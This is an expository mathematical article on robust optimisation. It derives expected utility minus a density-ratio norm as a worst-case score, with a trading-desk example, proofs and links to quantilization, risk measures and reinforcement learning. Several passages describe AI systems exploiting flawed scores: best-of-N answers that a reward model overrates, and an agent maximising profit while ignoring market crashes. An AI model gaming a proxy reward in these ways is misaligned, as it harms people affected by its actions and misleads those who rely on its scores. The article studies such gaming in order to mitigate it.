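# Expected value minus a density-ratio norm: where the penalty comes from and how it is used in robust optimisation

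## Reference distributions, density ratios and worst cases

Robust optimisation is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions based on faulty inputs. One of its formulas scores a random choice among options, using a utility function that gives each option a number for how good it is. The score is the expected utility of the choice minus a penalty that grows as the choice departs from a familiar pattern of behaviour. This equals the lowest expected utility the choice could bring if the utility function were wrong by a limited amount. Versions of the formula appear in mathematical finance, statistics, reinforcement learning and the theory of AI agents.

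The penalty addresses a common problem with scores, which are often accurate for ordinary options but inaccurate for unusual ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect of this problem. They had a small language model write N answers to each question, had a second model (a "reward model") score them, and kept the answer with the highest score. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the share of correct answers peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% when N reached 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The drop was smaller on a third set of problems, MATH-500, from 11.5% to 8.5%. A larger N makes it more likely that the model writes a good answer, but also that it writes a bad one that the reward model overrates, for instance because of its formatting.

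Decision analysts knew of a milder form of this problem long before. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) pointed out that estimates of value always contain some error, so anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect some disappointment. This is because overestimated options are more likely to rank at the top. The effect is worst for options with little data. Small schools, for example, often appear at both ends of rankings by test results, because an average over few pupils varies more from year to year.

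Error can come from noise, but also from a utility function that leaves out something that matters. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose utility function has no term for causing a crash. The omission does little harm as long as the agent trades roughly as people do. It becomes serious when the agent searches for the most profitable strategy of all, since some very profitable strategies may be ones that no human trader would try.

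### Three trading plans

Suppose a trading desk has three plans, A, B and C. Its traders have used A on 74% of days, B on 25% and C on 1%. A forecasting model rates A at 5, B at 6 and C at 9. An agent that maximises only this rating chooses C every day.

The traders' past frequencies form the reference distribution, written ν: the distribution on which the rating is trustworthy. The rating itself is the stated utility, U. The true utility, V, is the function that matters and that the agent cannot see. Any distribution that the agent might adopt instead of ν is a candidate distribution, μ. One candidate halves the use of A, doubles the use of B and gives the rest to C:

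| Plan | Reference ν | Stated utility U | Candidate μ | Density ratio h = μ/ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 6 | 0.50 | 2 |
| C | 0.01 | 9 | 0.13 | 13 |

The last column gives the density ratio, h, which is how many times more likely each plan is under the candidate than under the reference. Its average under ν is always 1 (here 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.01 × 13 = 1), because the candidate's probabilities add up to 1. The ratio also converts averages under one distribution into averages under the other. The candidate's expected utility, E_μ[U], equals the average of h times U under ν, which is 6.02 in the example, compared with 5.29 for the reference.

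Past experience provides little evidence about plan C. If the traders choose each day's plan independently, there is more than a one-in-three chance that nobody uses C in a hundred days. Suppose that its true utility were −41 instead of 9, and that the other two ratings were exact. The average size of the error over the desk's ordinary days would be only 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. The ratings can therefore have a small average error under ν and still be badly wrong at C, and an agent that moves all its probability to C faces the full error of 50. This move makes the density ratio 0 at A, 0 at B and 100 at C. If the traders had used plan C one day in a million, the ratio at C would be a million.

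A plan D that the traders never used has no finite ratio, since the calculation would divide by zero. The same restriction applies to distributions over a continuum of options. Mathematicians write the density ratio there as dμ/dν and call it the Radon–Nikodym derivative, and under mild conditions it exists exactly when μ gives no probability to any set of options to which ν gives none. If an agent chooses from a continuous range, such as a price or a dose, and the reference spreads its probability smoothly over that range, each exact value has reference probability zero. The agent therefore has to randomise, because settling on one exact value would leave it with no density ratio.

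### The size of a ratio

A penalty needs a single number for how far h strays, and L^p norms supply one. For a function f on the options and an exponent p of at least 1, the L^p norm under ν is

‖f‖_p = (E_ν[|f|^p])^(1/p),

that is, the p-th root of the ν-average of |f| to the power p. With p = 1 this is the plain average of |f|. With p = 2 it is the root mean square. For p = ∞ the norm is the largest value of |f|, leaving out any set of options that has probability zero under ν. The lecture notes by Roos (2020), in *Lp spaces*, build up the three cases in this order, and stress that none of these norms can detect what a function does on a set of probability zero.

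For the candidate in the table, the squares of the ratio are 0.25, 4 and 169. Their ν-average is 0.185 + 1 + 1.69 = 2.875, and the square root of that is about 1.70. The same calculation for other candidates gives:

| Candidate | Ratio at A, B, C | L^1 norm | L^2 norm | L^∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The mixed candidate | 0.5, 2, 13 | 1 | 1.70 | 13 |
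| Always B | 0, 4, 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The L^1 norm of a density ratio is 1 for every candidate, so it can't be used to compare them. The L^2 and L^∞ norms rank the candidates' distances from the reference differently. The mixed candidate is closer than "always B" by the L^2 norm but more than three times as far by the L^∞ norm, which depends only on the largest ratio. The mixed candidate's largest ratio comes from plan C, which it uses thirteen times as often as the traders did.

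Hölder's inequality links the norm of an error to the norm of a density ratio. It concerns two exponents p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, known as dual exponents. The pairs that matter most here are 2 with 2, and 1 with ∞ (in either order). The inequality reads

E_ν[|f g|] ≤ ‖f‖_p · ‖g‖_q.

In words, the average of a product is at most the product of its factors' norms. Roos notes that, for p between 1 and ∞, the two sides are equal exactly when |f|^p and |g|^q are proportional.

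In the trading desk example, let f be the error in the rating and g the density ratio. From here on, p is always the exponent for the error and q the exponent for the ratio. Suppose that the forecasting model overrates plan C by 5 and is right about A and B. The L^2 norm of this error under ν is √(0.01 × 25) = 0.5. The error costs the mixed candidate 0.13 × 5 = 0.65 in expectation, which is within the bound of 0.5 × 1.70 = 0.85. "Always C" loses 5, which equals its bound of 0.5 × 10. A candidate whose density ratio has a small norm cannot lose much to an error whose norm under ν is small, whichever plans the error affects.

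### Choosing against an opponent

Worst-case evaluation uses the bound to score candidates. It is a two-player game in which the first player picks a distribution μ, and then an opponent, who sees μ, picks the true utility V to make E_μ[V] as low as possible. The opponent must choose V from a fixed set called the perturbation class. Here the class is a ball around the stated utility U, consisting of all functions V with ‖U − V‖_p ≤ ε. The radius ε is the largest error that the worst case allows, in units of utility.

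The imagined opponent helps us find a minimum score for the candidate that holds whichever function in the class is true. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to reinforcement learning methods that maximise reward minus a penalty on the agent's policy. It shows that these methods amount to a game between the agent and an imagined adversary who alters the reward. The policy earns at least its penalised score for every altered reward in the permitted set, but there is no such guarantee if the true reward lies outside that set.

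In the trading-desk example, take p = 2 and ε = 0.5. Against "always C", the opponent puts all the permitted error on plan C and lowers its utility by 5, because √(0.01 × 25) = 0.5. The worst-case score is then 9 − 5 = 4. Against "always B", the same radius allows a reduction of only 1, since plan B has 25 times the reference probability, and the score is 5. "Always A" scores about 4.4. The mixed candidate has a worst case of 5.17, better than all three, because the opponent has to divide its error among several plans. With a single known utility function, a mixture could never beat its best component, because its expected utility is an average of theirs. In the worst-case game the agent does not know the true utility, so it can have a reason to randomise even among plans whose stated utilities differ.

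For every candidate that has a density ratio, the worst-case score is

E_μ[U] − ε‖dμ/dν‖_q,

an identity whose proof rests on Hölder's inequality. Even the reference pays a penalty of ε, because the opponent can lower the utility of every plan by that amount. A radius of zero gives back ordinary expected utility. The exponent matters as much as the radius, as the scores for ε = 0.5 make plain:

| Candidate | Expected stated utility | Score for p = ∞, q = 1 | Score for p = 2, q = 2 | Score for p = 1, q = ∞ |
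|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 5.29 | 4.79 | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| The mixed candidate | 6.02 | 5.52 | 5.17 | −0.48 |
| Always B | 6.00 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Always C | 9.00 | 8.50 | 4.00 | −41.00 |

With p = ∞, the rating of each plan is off by at most 0.5, so the agent can choose the plan with the highest rating. With p = 1, only the average error is bounded, so the true utility of plan C could be as low as −41, and the best of the four candidates is to carry on as the traders did. In the middle case, the mixture is best. An agent that uses the formula therefore needs to choose p, which reflects how concentrated the errors can be, as well as ε, which limits their size.

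Any candidate that gives positive probability to plan D, which the traders never used, has a worst-case score of minus infinity under every exponent. The norms ignore sets of probability zero, so the opponent can lower D's utility as far as it likes without using up any of the radius. Ruling out D is sensible if D is reckless, but wasteful if it is a sound plan that nobody had thought of. The choice of reference distribution therefore matters a great deal. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. For a language model, the natural reference is the distribution of its answers without any selection.

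The norm penalty dates back to at least 2002, when *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) derived a constant times ‖dQ/dP‖_q as the penalty in a measure of financial risk. An online post on robust optimisation later stated the version with an uncertain utility function, calling it the "Lp Ball Theorem". In the post, the agent chooses the distribution μ and the opponent chooses the utility function, so the penalty counts against plans of action with a large density ratio. In the financial version, the investor's position is fixed, and the worst case is the distribution Q that maximises expected loss minus the penalty. The penalty therefore counts against scenarios with a large density ratio, which keeps far-fetched scenarios from dominating the risk assessment.

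## How a worst case becomes a penalty on the density ratio

For a fixed candidate μ with density ratio h, the identity to prove is

min E_μ[V] over all V with ‖U − V‖_p ≤ ε  =  E_μ[U] − ε‖h‖_q.

The proof is easier to follow if we treat the error as the unknown. Let g = U − V be the amount by which the stated utility overrates each option. The opponent picks g, subject to ‖g‖_p ≤ ε, and the candidate's expected true utility is E_μ[U] − E_μ[g]. The opponent can't change E_μ[U], so it maximises E_μ[g].

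Hölder's inequality limits how large it can get. Because h converts averages under ν into averages under μ,

E_μ[g] = E_ν[h g] ≤ ‖g‖_p · ‖h‖_q ≤ ε‖h‖_q.

The candidate's expected true utility is therefore at least E_μ[U] − ε‖h‖_q for every V in the ball. The proof must still show that some permitted error lowers expected utility by the full ε‖h‖_q, since otherwise the bound would be too pessimistic.

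One permitted error does. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, it is

g*(x) = ε · (h(x) / ‖h‖_q)^(q−1).

To check its norm, rearrange 1/p + 1/q = 1 into (q − 1)p = q. Raising g* to the power p then gives ε^p · h^q / ‖h‖_q^q. The ν-average of h^q is ‖h‖_q^q by definition, so the ν-average of (g*)^p is ε^p, and g* has norm exactly ε. The damage it does is

E_ν[h g*] = ε · E_ν[h^q] / ‖h‖_q^(q−1) = ε‖h‖_q,

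which equals the upper limit from Hölder's inequality. That completes the proof.

The trading desk's mixed candidate, with ratios 0.5, 2 and 13, illustrates g*. For p = 2 the exponent q − 1 is 1, so the opponent lowers each plan's utility in proportion to its density ratio. With ε = 0.5 the reductions are 0.15 for plan A, 0.59 for plan B and 3.83 for plan C. The candidate uses C on only 13% of days, but C contributes 0.50 to the total expected loss of 0.85.

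This is an instance of the duality between L^p and L^q. According to *Hölder's inequality*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia nLab, every function in one of the two spaces defines a linear map on the other with the same norm as the function. Here the function is the density ratio h, and the map takes an error to the expected loss it causes. The norm ‖h‖_q is therefore the largest expected loss per unit of error.

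### Extreme exponents and infinite penalties

The formula for g* also covers p = ∞, where q − 1 = 0. The opponent then lowers the utility of every option by ε, so the loss is ε for every candidate. The formula does not apply when p = 1, because q is infinite. In that case the opponent does best to lower utility only on the options with the largest ratio. Suppose that h equals its largest value M on a set of reference probability s, and the opponent lowers utility by ε/s only on that set. The average size of this error under ν is ε. The candidate gives the set probability Ms, so its loss is Ms · ε/s = εM, which agrees with the identity.

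h can come arbitrarily close to M without equaling it on any set of positive probability. The opponent can then make the loss arbitrarily close to εM but cannot reach it, so the "min" in the identity is strictly an infimum.

The worst case is minus infinity for a candidate that uses options outside the reference's range, like the trading desk's plan D. It can also be minus infinity for a candidate that stays inside that range. Let ν be uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1, and take the density ratio h(x) = 1/(2√(1 − x)). Its average is 1, so it defines a probability distribution, but the average of its square is infinite. For p = 2, the opponent can therefore make the loss arbitrarily large by concentrating the error ever closer to x = 1. For p = 4, the dual exponent is 4/3, so the norm and the candidate's score are both finite.

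Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, proved the same identity for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states, takes an action in each one and collects a reward. The agent knows how its actions change the state, but the true reward may lie anywhere in an L^p ball around the stated one. The occupancy measure d, which is the discounted time the agent's policy spends in each state-action pair, replaces μ. The worst-case return is the ordinary return minus the ball's radius times ‖d‖_q.

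The ball in their main result weights every state-action pair equally, so there is no reference distribution, and the penalty is smallest for a policy that spreads its time evenly over all pairs. An appendix adds weights, and if each pair is weighted by its probability under ν, the penalty becomes the L^q norm of the density ratio d/ν, which favours policies with d close to ν. Gadot and colleagues assume that every weight is positive, which rules out infinite penalties. Their formula for the worst reward in the weighted case omits a factor of w^(−1/p), where w is the weight, but their formula for the worst-case return is correct.

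### Overrating and underrating

The worst perturbation g* is never negative, so the opponent only lowers utilities. It is allowed to raise some, but that would use up part of the radius and help the agent.

The perturbation class can therefore be much larger than the ball without changing the score. The larger class contains every V with ‖(U − V)_+‖_p ≤ ε, where (z)_+ = max(z, 0). This limits only how far U overrates options, so V may exceed U by any amount. The proof with Hölder's inequality still works because E_μ[g] ≤ E_μ[(g)_+]. This class is also the largest that gives every candidate the same score as the ball.

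A trading desk that wants the guarantee needs to know how badly its model overrates plans, but can ignore how badly it underrates them. If a plan rated 2 is really worth 50, the agent may miss a good opportunity, but it will not do worse than its score.

The adversaries behind some other penalties do raise utilities. Brekelmans and colleagues studied penalties based on the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio under the candidate. They found that the adversary must offset each reduction with an increase elsewhere. In one of their examples, an agent walks across a grid, earning 5 for reaching a goal and losing 1 for stepping into water. In the square next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

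### The best distribution

So far the candidate has been fixed. An agent that can choose any distribution should choose the one with the highest score. For p between 1 and ∞, this distribution has a simple form.

Suppose that the agent moves a tiny amount of probability onto an option x. Per unit of probability, its expected stated utility rises by U(x), and the norm ‖h‖_q rises by (h(x)/‖h‖_q)^(q−1). The marginal value of probability at x is therefore

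U(x) − ε · (h(x)/‖h‖_q)^(q−1),

which is the stated utility minus the worst perturbation. At the best distribution this quantity must equal the same number, b, for every option in use. Otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from an option with a lower marginal value to one with a higher value. An option that the agent leaves out has h(x) = 0 and a marginal value of U(x), which must be at most b.

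Solving for h, with the help of 1/(q − 1) = p − 1, gives

h(x) = ‖h‖_q · ((U(x) − b)_+ / ε)^(p−1).

The best candidate thus gives no probability to options with a stated utility of b or less. Above b, it multiplies the reference probability by a power of the distance from b. The number b is the threshold, and an equation determines it. Taking the L^q norm of both sides and cancelling ‖h‖_q leaves

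‖(U − b)_+‖_p = ε.

The amount by which utility exceeds b, counted as zero where it doesn't, must have norm ε. This norm falls continuously to zero as b rises towards the highest utility and grows without limit as b falls, so each positive radius ε has exactly one threshold b.

The online "Lp Ball Theorem" uses a similar argument about shifting probability, but presents it as heuristic and does not determine b. One of two ways to make the argument rigorous is to use concavity. The score is concave because the expected utility is linear in μ and the norm is convex. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so a distribution that no small shift can improve has the highest possible score.

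The other way avoids derivatives and also shows what b means. The utility function min(U, b) equals U where U is at most b, and equals b elsewhere. Its distance from U is ‖(U − b)_+‖_p, which equals ε, so the opponent may choose it. Since this function never exceeds b, no candidate's expected value under it can exceed b, and so no candidate has a worst-case score above b.

It remains to show that the candidate with h proportional to (U − b)_+^(p−1) scores exactly b. For this candidate, h^q is proportional to (U − b)_+^p, which is the condition for the two sides of Hölder's inequality to be equal. All of its probability lies above b, so

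E_μ[U] − b = E_ν[h · (U − b)_+] = ‖h‖_q · ε,

and subtracting the penalty from E_μ[U] leaves b. The threshold is therefore also the utility that the agent can guarantee. There is no second candidate with the same score, since for these exponents the norm is strictly convex among functions that all average 1.

Against the best candidate, the worst true utility is min(U, b). The opponent lowers the utility of every chosen option to b, which leaves the agent indifferent among them. Brekelmans and colleagues describe the same indifference for divergence penalties and relate it to Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing their own. The value of the game is the same whoever moves first, but the agent needs to randomise only if it moves first. If the opponent moves first, it chooses min(U, b), and the agent can then get b from any single option with U above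 b.

For the trading desk with p = 2, the threshold equation gives these results:

| Radius ε | Threshold b | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.00 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5.32 | 0% | 82.2% | 17.8% |
| 1 | 4.47 | 47.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 69.7% | 28.6% | 1.7% |

With a radius of up to 0.3, the agent always chooses plan C. At a radius of 0.5, the best candidate guarantees a utility of 5.32, slightly more than the mixed candidate's 5.17. It drops plan A, which the traders used on 74% of days, because A's rating of 5 is below the threshold. As the radius grows further, the plans' shares approach, but never reach, the traders' 74%, 25% and 1%.

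All this assumes that the agent can choose any distribution, which it can't do in a Markov decision process because the states it reaches depend on its earlier actions. Gadot and colleagues therefore have no closed formula for the best policy. They improve the policy in small steps, each time recomputing the worst-case reward for the current policy and using it in place of the stated reward. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, they prove that the gap to the best worst-case return shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps. The proof does not cover p = 1, where the penalty can have kinks.

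### Three exponents on one example

A continuous example makes it easier to compare exponents. Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, let ν be uniform, and let the stated utility of x be x. The radius is 0.02, or 2% of the distance between the worst option and the best.

**With p = 1**, the exponent p − 1 is zero, so h is constant above the threshold and zero below it. The agent samples evenly from the top of the reference distribution, which AI researchers call quantilizing. The average of (x − b)_+ is the area of a triangle, (1 − b)²/2, and setting it to 0.02 gives b = 0.8. So the agent samples from the best fifth of options, each of which is five times as likely as under the reference. Its mean stated utility is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, which leaves a guaranteed utility of 0.8.

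The short proof with min(U, b) works here too, but there may be more than one best candidate when several options share the threshold utility. The opponent also has more freedom because the ratio is the same across the whole top fifth. The agent loses the same amount whether the opponent spreads the error over that fifth or puts all of it on the top hundredth.

**With p = 2**, the density ratio of an option is proportional to its distance above the threshold b. The threshold equation is (1 − b)³/3 = 0.0004, which gives b ≈ 0.894. The mean lies two-thirds of the way from b to 1, at about 0.965. The L^2 norm of the ratio is about 3.54, the penalty is 0.071, and the guaranteed utility is again b.

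When p = ∞, the penalty is 0.02 for every candidate that has a density ratio, so the agent just maximises stated utility. It can bring its score as close to 0.98 as it likes by sampling from a very thin slice at the top, but it can't reach 0.98, because a candidate that always chose x = 1 would have no density ratio.

Other exponents fill the gap between sampling and maximising:

| p | q | Guaranteed utility (= b) | Mean stated utility | Penalty | Largest density ratio |
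|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.894 | 0.965 | 0.071 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 0.940 | 0.988 | 0.048 | 66.3 |
| 10 | 10/9 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.032 | 282 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.980 (limit) | 1.000 (limit) | 0.020 | no limit |

### Why equal radii do not mean equal caution

The guarantees in the table rest on different assumptions, so the rise in guaranteed utility from 0.8 to 0.98 doesn't show that a higher exponent is better. For any function, the L^p norm under a probability distribution never falls as p rises. An error with an L^∞ norm of 0.02 therefore has an L^1 norm of at most 0.02, but an error with an L^1 norm of 0.02 can have a much larger L^∞ norm. At equal radii, the ball for p = ∞ lies inside the ball for p = 2, which lies inside the ball for p = 1. The agent with p = 1 gets a lower guarantee because it guards against more errors.

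A fairer comparison starts from one particular error and gives each agent the smallest radius that covers it. The next table does this for three errors in the uniform example, all with an L^1 norm of 0.02:

| Error in the stated utility | L^1, L^2 and L^∞ norms | Guarantee, p = 1 | Guarantee, p = 2 | Guarantee, p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every option 0.02 too high | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
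| Top tenth 0.2 too high | 0.02, 0.063, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Top hundredth 2 too high | 0.02, 0.2, 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 | −1.00 |

If the error is the same everywhere, the options are still ranked correctly, so maximising is right. If the error is concentrated in a narrow spike, only its L^1 norm stays small, and sampling evenly gives by far the best guarantee. In the middle row, the three agents have almost equal guarantees, even though their radii differ by a factor of ten.

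These figures are guarantees, and an agent may do better. In the last row, the agent with p = 2 would have a true expected utility of about 0.76, because the actual spike is not the error an opponent would choose against it. The maximiser does no better than its guarantee, because it chooses from the top hundredth and incurs the full error of 2.

The agent's caution also depends on the scale of the utility function. Doubling every rating without doubling ε makes the agent bolder, even though it has learned nothing new about the options.

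### Changing the perturbation class

The norm penalty comes from restricting the errors to a ball, and other classes of errors lead to other penalties. For example, we could also assume that the errors average to zero, as they do over the training data in least-squares regression with a constant term. The opponent must then choose an error g with E_ν[g] = 0 and ‖g‖_2 ≤ ε.

Subtracting 1 from h now makes no difference to the loss, since E_ν[1 · g] is zero. Hölder's inequality with p = q = 2 gives

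E_μ[g] = E_ν[(h − 1) g] ≤ ε‖h − 1‖_2.

The ν-average of (h − 1)² is called the chi-squared divergence, χ², and the new penalty is ε√χ². Since h averages 1 under ν, the squared L^2 norm of h is 1 + χ², so the penalty for the full ball is ε√(1 + χ²). The opponent achieves the new penalty with g = ε(h − 1)/√χ². This error averages zero under ν and raises the utility of options that the candidate uses less often than the reference does.

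The 1 under the root comes from errors that affect all options equally. An opponent who can choose any error in the full ball can split it into a uniform reduction and a part that averages zero. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared norms of the two parts add up to ε². One unit of uniform reduction lowers every candidate's value by 1, and one unit of the other part lowers it by up to √χ². The opponent's best split lowers the value by ε√(1 + χ²). If errors must average zero, the uniform part disappears and the penalty is ε√χ².

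Requiring the errors to average zero hardly matters for a candidate far from the reference. In the uniform example with p = 2 and ε = 0.02, it raises the best guarantee only from 0.894 to 0.897. Close to the reference, the two penalties grow at very different rates. Moving from the reference to a candidate with χ² = 0.01 adds 0.005ε to the penalty for the full ball, but 0.1ε, twenty times as much, to the penalty for errors that average zero. The full-ball penalty is already ε at the reference and barely increases with the first small steps away, while the other penalty starts at zero and grows in proportion to the size of the step.

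This affects whether the agent departs from the reference at all. With the full ball and p = 2, the agent always departs at least slightly if the stated utilities differ, however large the radius. If errors must average zero, the agent keeps exactly to the reference whenever the radius ε is at least the standard deviation of the stated utility under ν. For the trading desk, this standard deviation is about 0.57. At a radius of 1, the agent with the full ball cuts plan A from 74% to 48%, while an agent that assumes errors average zero trades exactly as the traders did. At a radius of 0.5, both agents drop plan A and use C about equally often (18% and 16%).

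The same condition also changes the case p = ∞, where the penalty becomes ε times the average distance of h from its median under ν. The penalty is therefore no longer the same for every candidate. It is half as large for the mixed candidate as for "always B" or "always C", and it is zero for the reference. In general, the penalty is ε times the smallest L^q distance between h and any constant. For q = 2 the nearest constant is the mean, 1, so the penalty is ε times the square root of the χ² divergence.

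With the KL penalties that Brekelmans and colleagues studied, as with this class, the adversary cannot lower the utility of the reference policy, so that policy incurs no penalty. The adversary must keep the reference average of exp(β · g) at or below 1, where β is the inverse of the penalty's strength. Because the exponential function is convex, this means g can't have a positive average under the reference.

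A class can also limit the error at each option x separately, to at most r(x). The opponent then lowers the value of each option by the full r(x), and the penalty is the average of r under the candidate μ. This penalty is linear in μ, so the agent can choose the option with the highest U(x) − r(x) and has no reason to randomise. The earlier examples gave mixtures because the opponent had a single radius to divide among all the options, so lowering one option more left less for the others.

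Gadot and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in a small Markov decision process. They trained one policy against an adversary with a separate L^2 radius in each state and another against an adversary with a single radius for the whole reward function. They then drew 1,000 reward functions from a normal distribution around the stated one, with errors correlated across states and actions, and looked at the worst 5% of results. The policy trained with a single radius did better, and its results depended less on the exact radius. They repeated the comparison for a range of radii, which matters because a radius of 0.5 in every state permits much more total error than a single radius of 0.5, so a comparison at one shared value would reveal little. The experiment is evidence for sharing one radius, but not for penalising the density ratio, because its L^2 ball had no reference weights.

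Brekelmans and colleagues work in the other direction, starting from a penalty and deriving the corresponding class of reward errors. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) does the same for convex penalties in general. The adversary's objective includes a term that discourages changes to the reward, and the convex conjugate of the penalty determines this term. For a norm penalty, the term is zero for errors within the radius and infinite beyond it, which restricts the adversary to the ball. Other penalties can produce a term that increases gradually with the size of the error.

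Adding a penalty to an agent's objective therefore also means assuming, even if unintentionally, that only certain errors are possible. It can be more natural to start with the possible errors and derive the penalty from them. For example, a reward model's developer may know little about the size of its errors but have an estimate of how closely it correlates with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses such a correlation to define which errors are possible and derives a different penalty, which depends on the policy's expected proxy reward as well as its distance from the reference.

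## Squared penalties, relative entropy and hard limits

Instead of penalising the norm, an agent's designer may cap it, penalise its square, or penalise the KL divergence, also called relative entropy. With the right constant, a cap or a squared penalty usually leads to the same distribution as the norm penalty. That constant depends on the utility function, however, so if the utility function changes and the constants stay fixed, the agents choose different distributions. The KL penalty produces a distribution of a different shape.

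### A cap on the norm

Suppose that the agent maximises E_μ[U] among candidates with ‖h‖_q ≤ C. The cap C must be at least 1, since no density ratio has a smaller norm. To see how much the agent can achieve, pick any number t. Because h averages 1 under ν,

E_μ[U] = t + E_ν[h(U − t)] ≤ t + E_ν[h(U − t)_+] ≤ t + C‖(U − t)_+‖_p.

The first inequality drops the negative part of U − t, and the second is Hölder's. Every t gives an upper bound, and the lowest of them is

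min over t of t + C‖(U − t)_+‖_p.

For p between 1 and ∞, the derivative of this expression with respect to t is

1 − C · E_ν[(U − t)_+^(p−1)] / ‖(U − t)_+‖_p^(p−1).

The candidate whose density ratio is proportional to (U − t)_+^(p−1) has L^q norm ‖(U − t)_+‖_p^(p−1) / E_ν[(U − t)_+^(p−1)], so the derivative is zero exactly when this norm equals C. Both inequalities then hold with equality, and the candidate reaches the bound. The best distribution under a cap therefore has the same shape as under the norm penalty, with t as the threshold, unless the cap is too loose to matter. On the trading desk with q = 2, "always C" has a norm of 10, so a cap above 10 changes nothing.

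The formula also works for p = 1. In the uniform example with C = 5, the expression is t + 5(1 − t)²/2. It is smallest at t = 0.8, where it equals 0.9, the mean stated utility of the best fifth of options.

The same minimum appears in finance. Krokhmal (2007), in *Higher moment coherent risk measures*, introduced a family of risk measures whose p = 1 case is Conditional Value-at-Risk, the average loss in the worst cases. Bonalli, Bonnet-Weill and Pfeiffer (2025), in *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport*, prove the identity for p between 1 and ∞. In their setting, U is a loss and the density ratio makes bad scenarios more likely, so the calculation gives an investor the loss to prepare for. For an agent, the same calculation gives the highest stated utility within its cap.

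A penalty with radius ε leads to the same choice as a cap C at which the best value rises by ε per unit of C. In the uniform example with p = 1, the best value under a cap is 1 − 1/(2C), which rises at a rate of 0.02 per unit of C when C = 5. An agent with a penalty of ε = 0.02 per unit of norm therefore chooses a norm of 5 without a cap. The advantage of a cap is that a designer can set it without estimating ε. If the error turns out to have norm ε, the agent loses at most Cε.

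With p = 1 and a short list of options, a cap can produce answers that are never the unique optimum under the penalty. A cap of 5 on the largest ratio makes the trading desk use plan C on 5% of days and plan B on 95%. Under the norm penalty, the desk copies the traders if ε is above 0.29 and always picks C if ε is below 0.03. Between those values, it drops plan A and uses B and C in the traders' proportions, which puts C at 3.8%. The 95–5 split is optimal only when ε is exactly 0.03, where it ties with other candidates.

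### A penalty on the square

The squared L^2 norm is a plain average, E_ν[h²], which makes it convenient to estimate from samples. An agent with this penalty maximises

E_μ[U] − λ‖h‖_2².

Since ‖h‖_2² = 1 + χ², this is a chi-squared penalty plus a constant. To compare it with the norm penalty, note that for any positive ε and λ,

ε‖h‖_2 ≤ λ‖h‖_2² + ε²/(4λ),

because the right side minus the left is a perfect square. The two sides are equal when ‖h‖_2 = ε/(2λ). So the squared score, less the constant ε²/(4λ), never exceeds the norm score of the same candidate.

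Let h* be the best density ratio under the norm penalty, and set λ = ε/(2‖h*‖_2). Subtracting the constant then makes the two scores equal at h*. A candidate with a higher squared score than h* would also have a higher norm score, which is impossible, so h* is best under both penalties.

In the uniform example with ε = 0.02, the norm of h* is about 3.54, which gives λ ≈ 0.0028. The squared penalty at h* is 0.035, half of the norm penalty. The maximised score is therefore 0.929, but the agent can guarantee only 0.894 at this radius. The difference is the other half of the norm penalty, ε²/(4λ), which must be subtracted from the squared score to get the guarantee.

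The opponent behind a squared penalty has no fixed budget. It may choose any error g, but it pays ‖g‖_2²/(4λ) for it:

λ‖h‖_2² = max over g of E_μ[g] − ‖g‖_2²/(4λ).

Its best choice is g = 2λh, an error of norm 2λ‖h‖_2. The more the agent concentrates its probability, the more the opponent spends.

This is why a λ fixed in advance goes wrong when the ratings change. Suppose every rating in the uniform example doubles while the errors stay the same. With ε still at 0.02, the norm of the best candidate rises from 3.54 to 4.46, and the matching λ falls from 0.0028 to 0.0022. An agent that keeps the old λ reaches a norm of only 4.21, as if ε had grown to 0.024. If the doubling is only a change of units, the errors double too, and both ε and λ must double to leave the choice unchanged.

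One remedy is to adjust the weight during training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) do this in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* for agents that must withstand disturbed observations, which is a different problem from wrong rewards. They treat a fixed penalty weight as a special case of a constrained problem and raise the weight whenever the policy violates the constraint.

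### Every convex penalty has an opponent

The same reasoning covers any convex penalty Ω(μ), apart from some technical conditions. Define its convex conjugate as

Ω*(g) = max over μ of E_μ[g] − Ω(μ).

Ω*(g) is the best score that an agent with penalty Ω could get if g were its utility function. It follows that E_μ[g] − Ω*(g) ≤ Ω(μ) for every g, and by a standard theorem of convex analysis, we can choose g to make the two sides as close as we like. The penalty Ω(μ) is therefore the most that an opponent can gain by choosing the error g, if Ω*(g) is subtracted from its gain E_μ[g].

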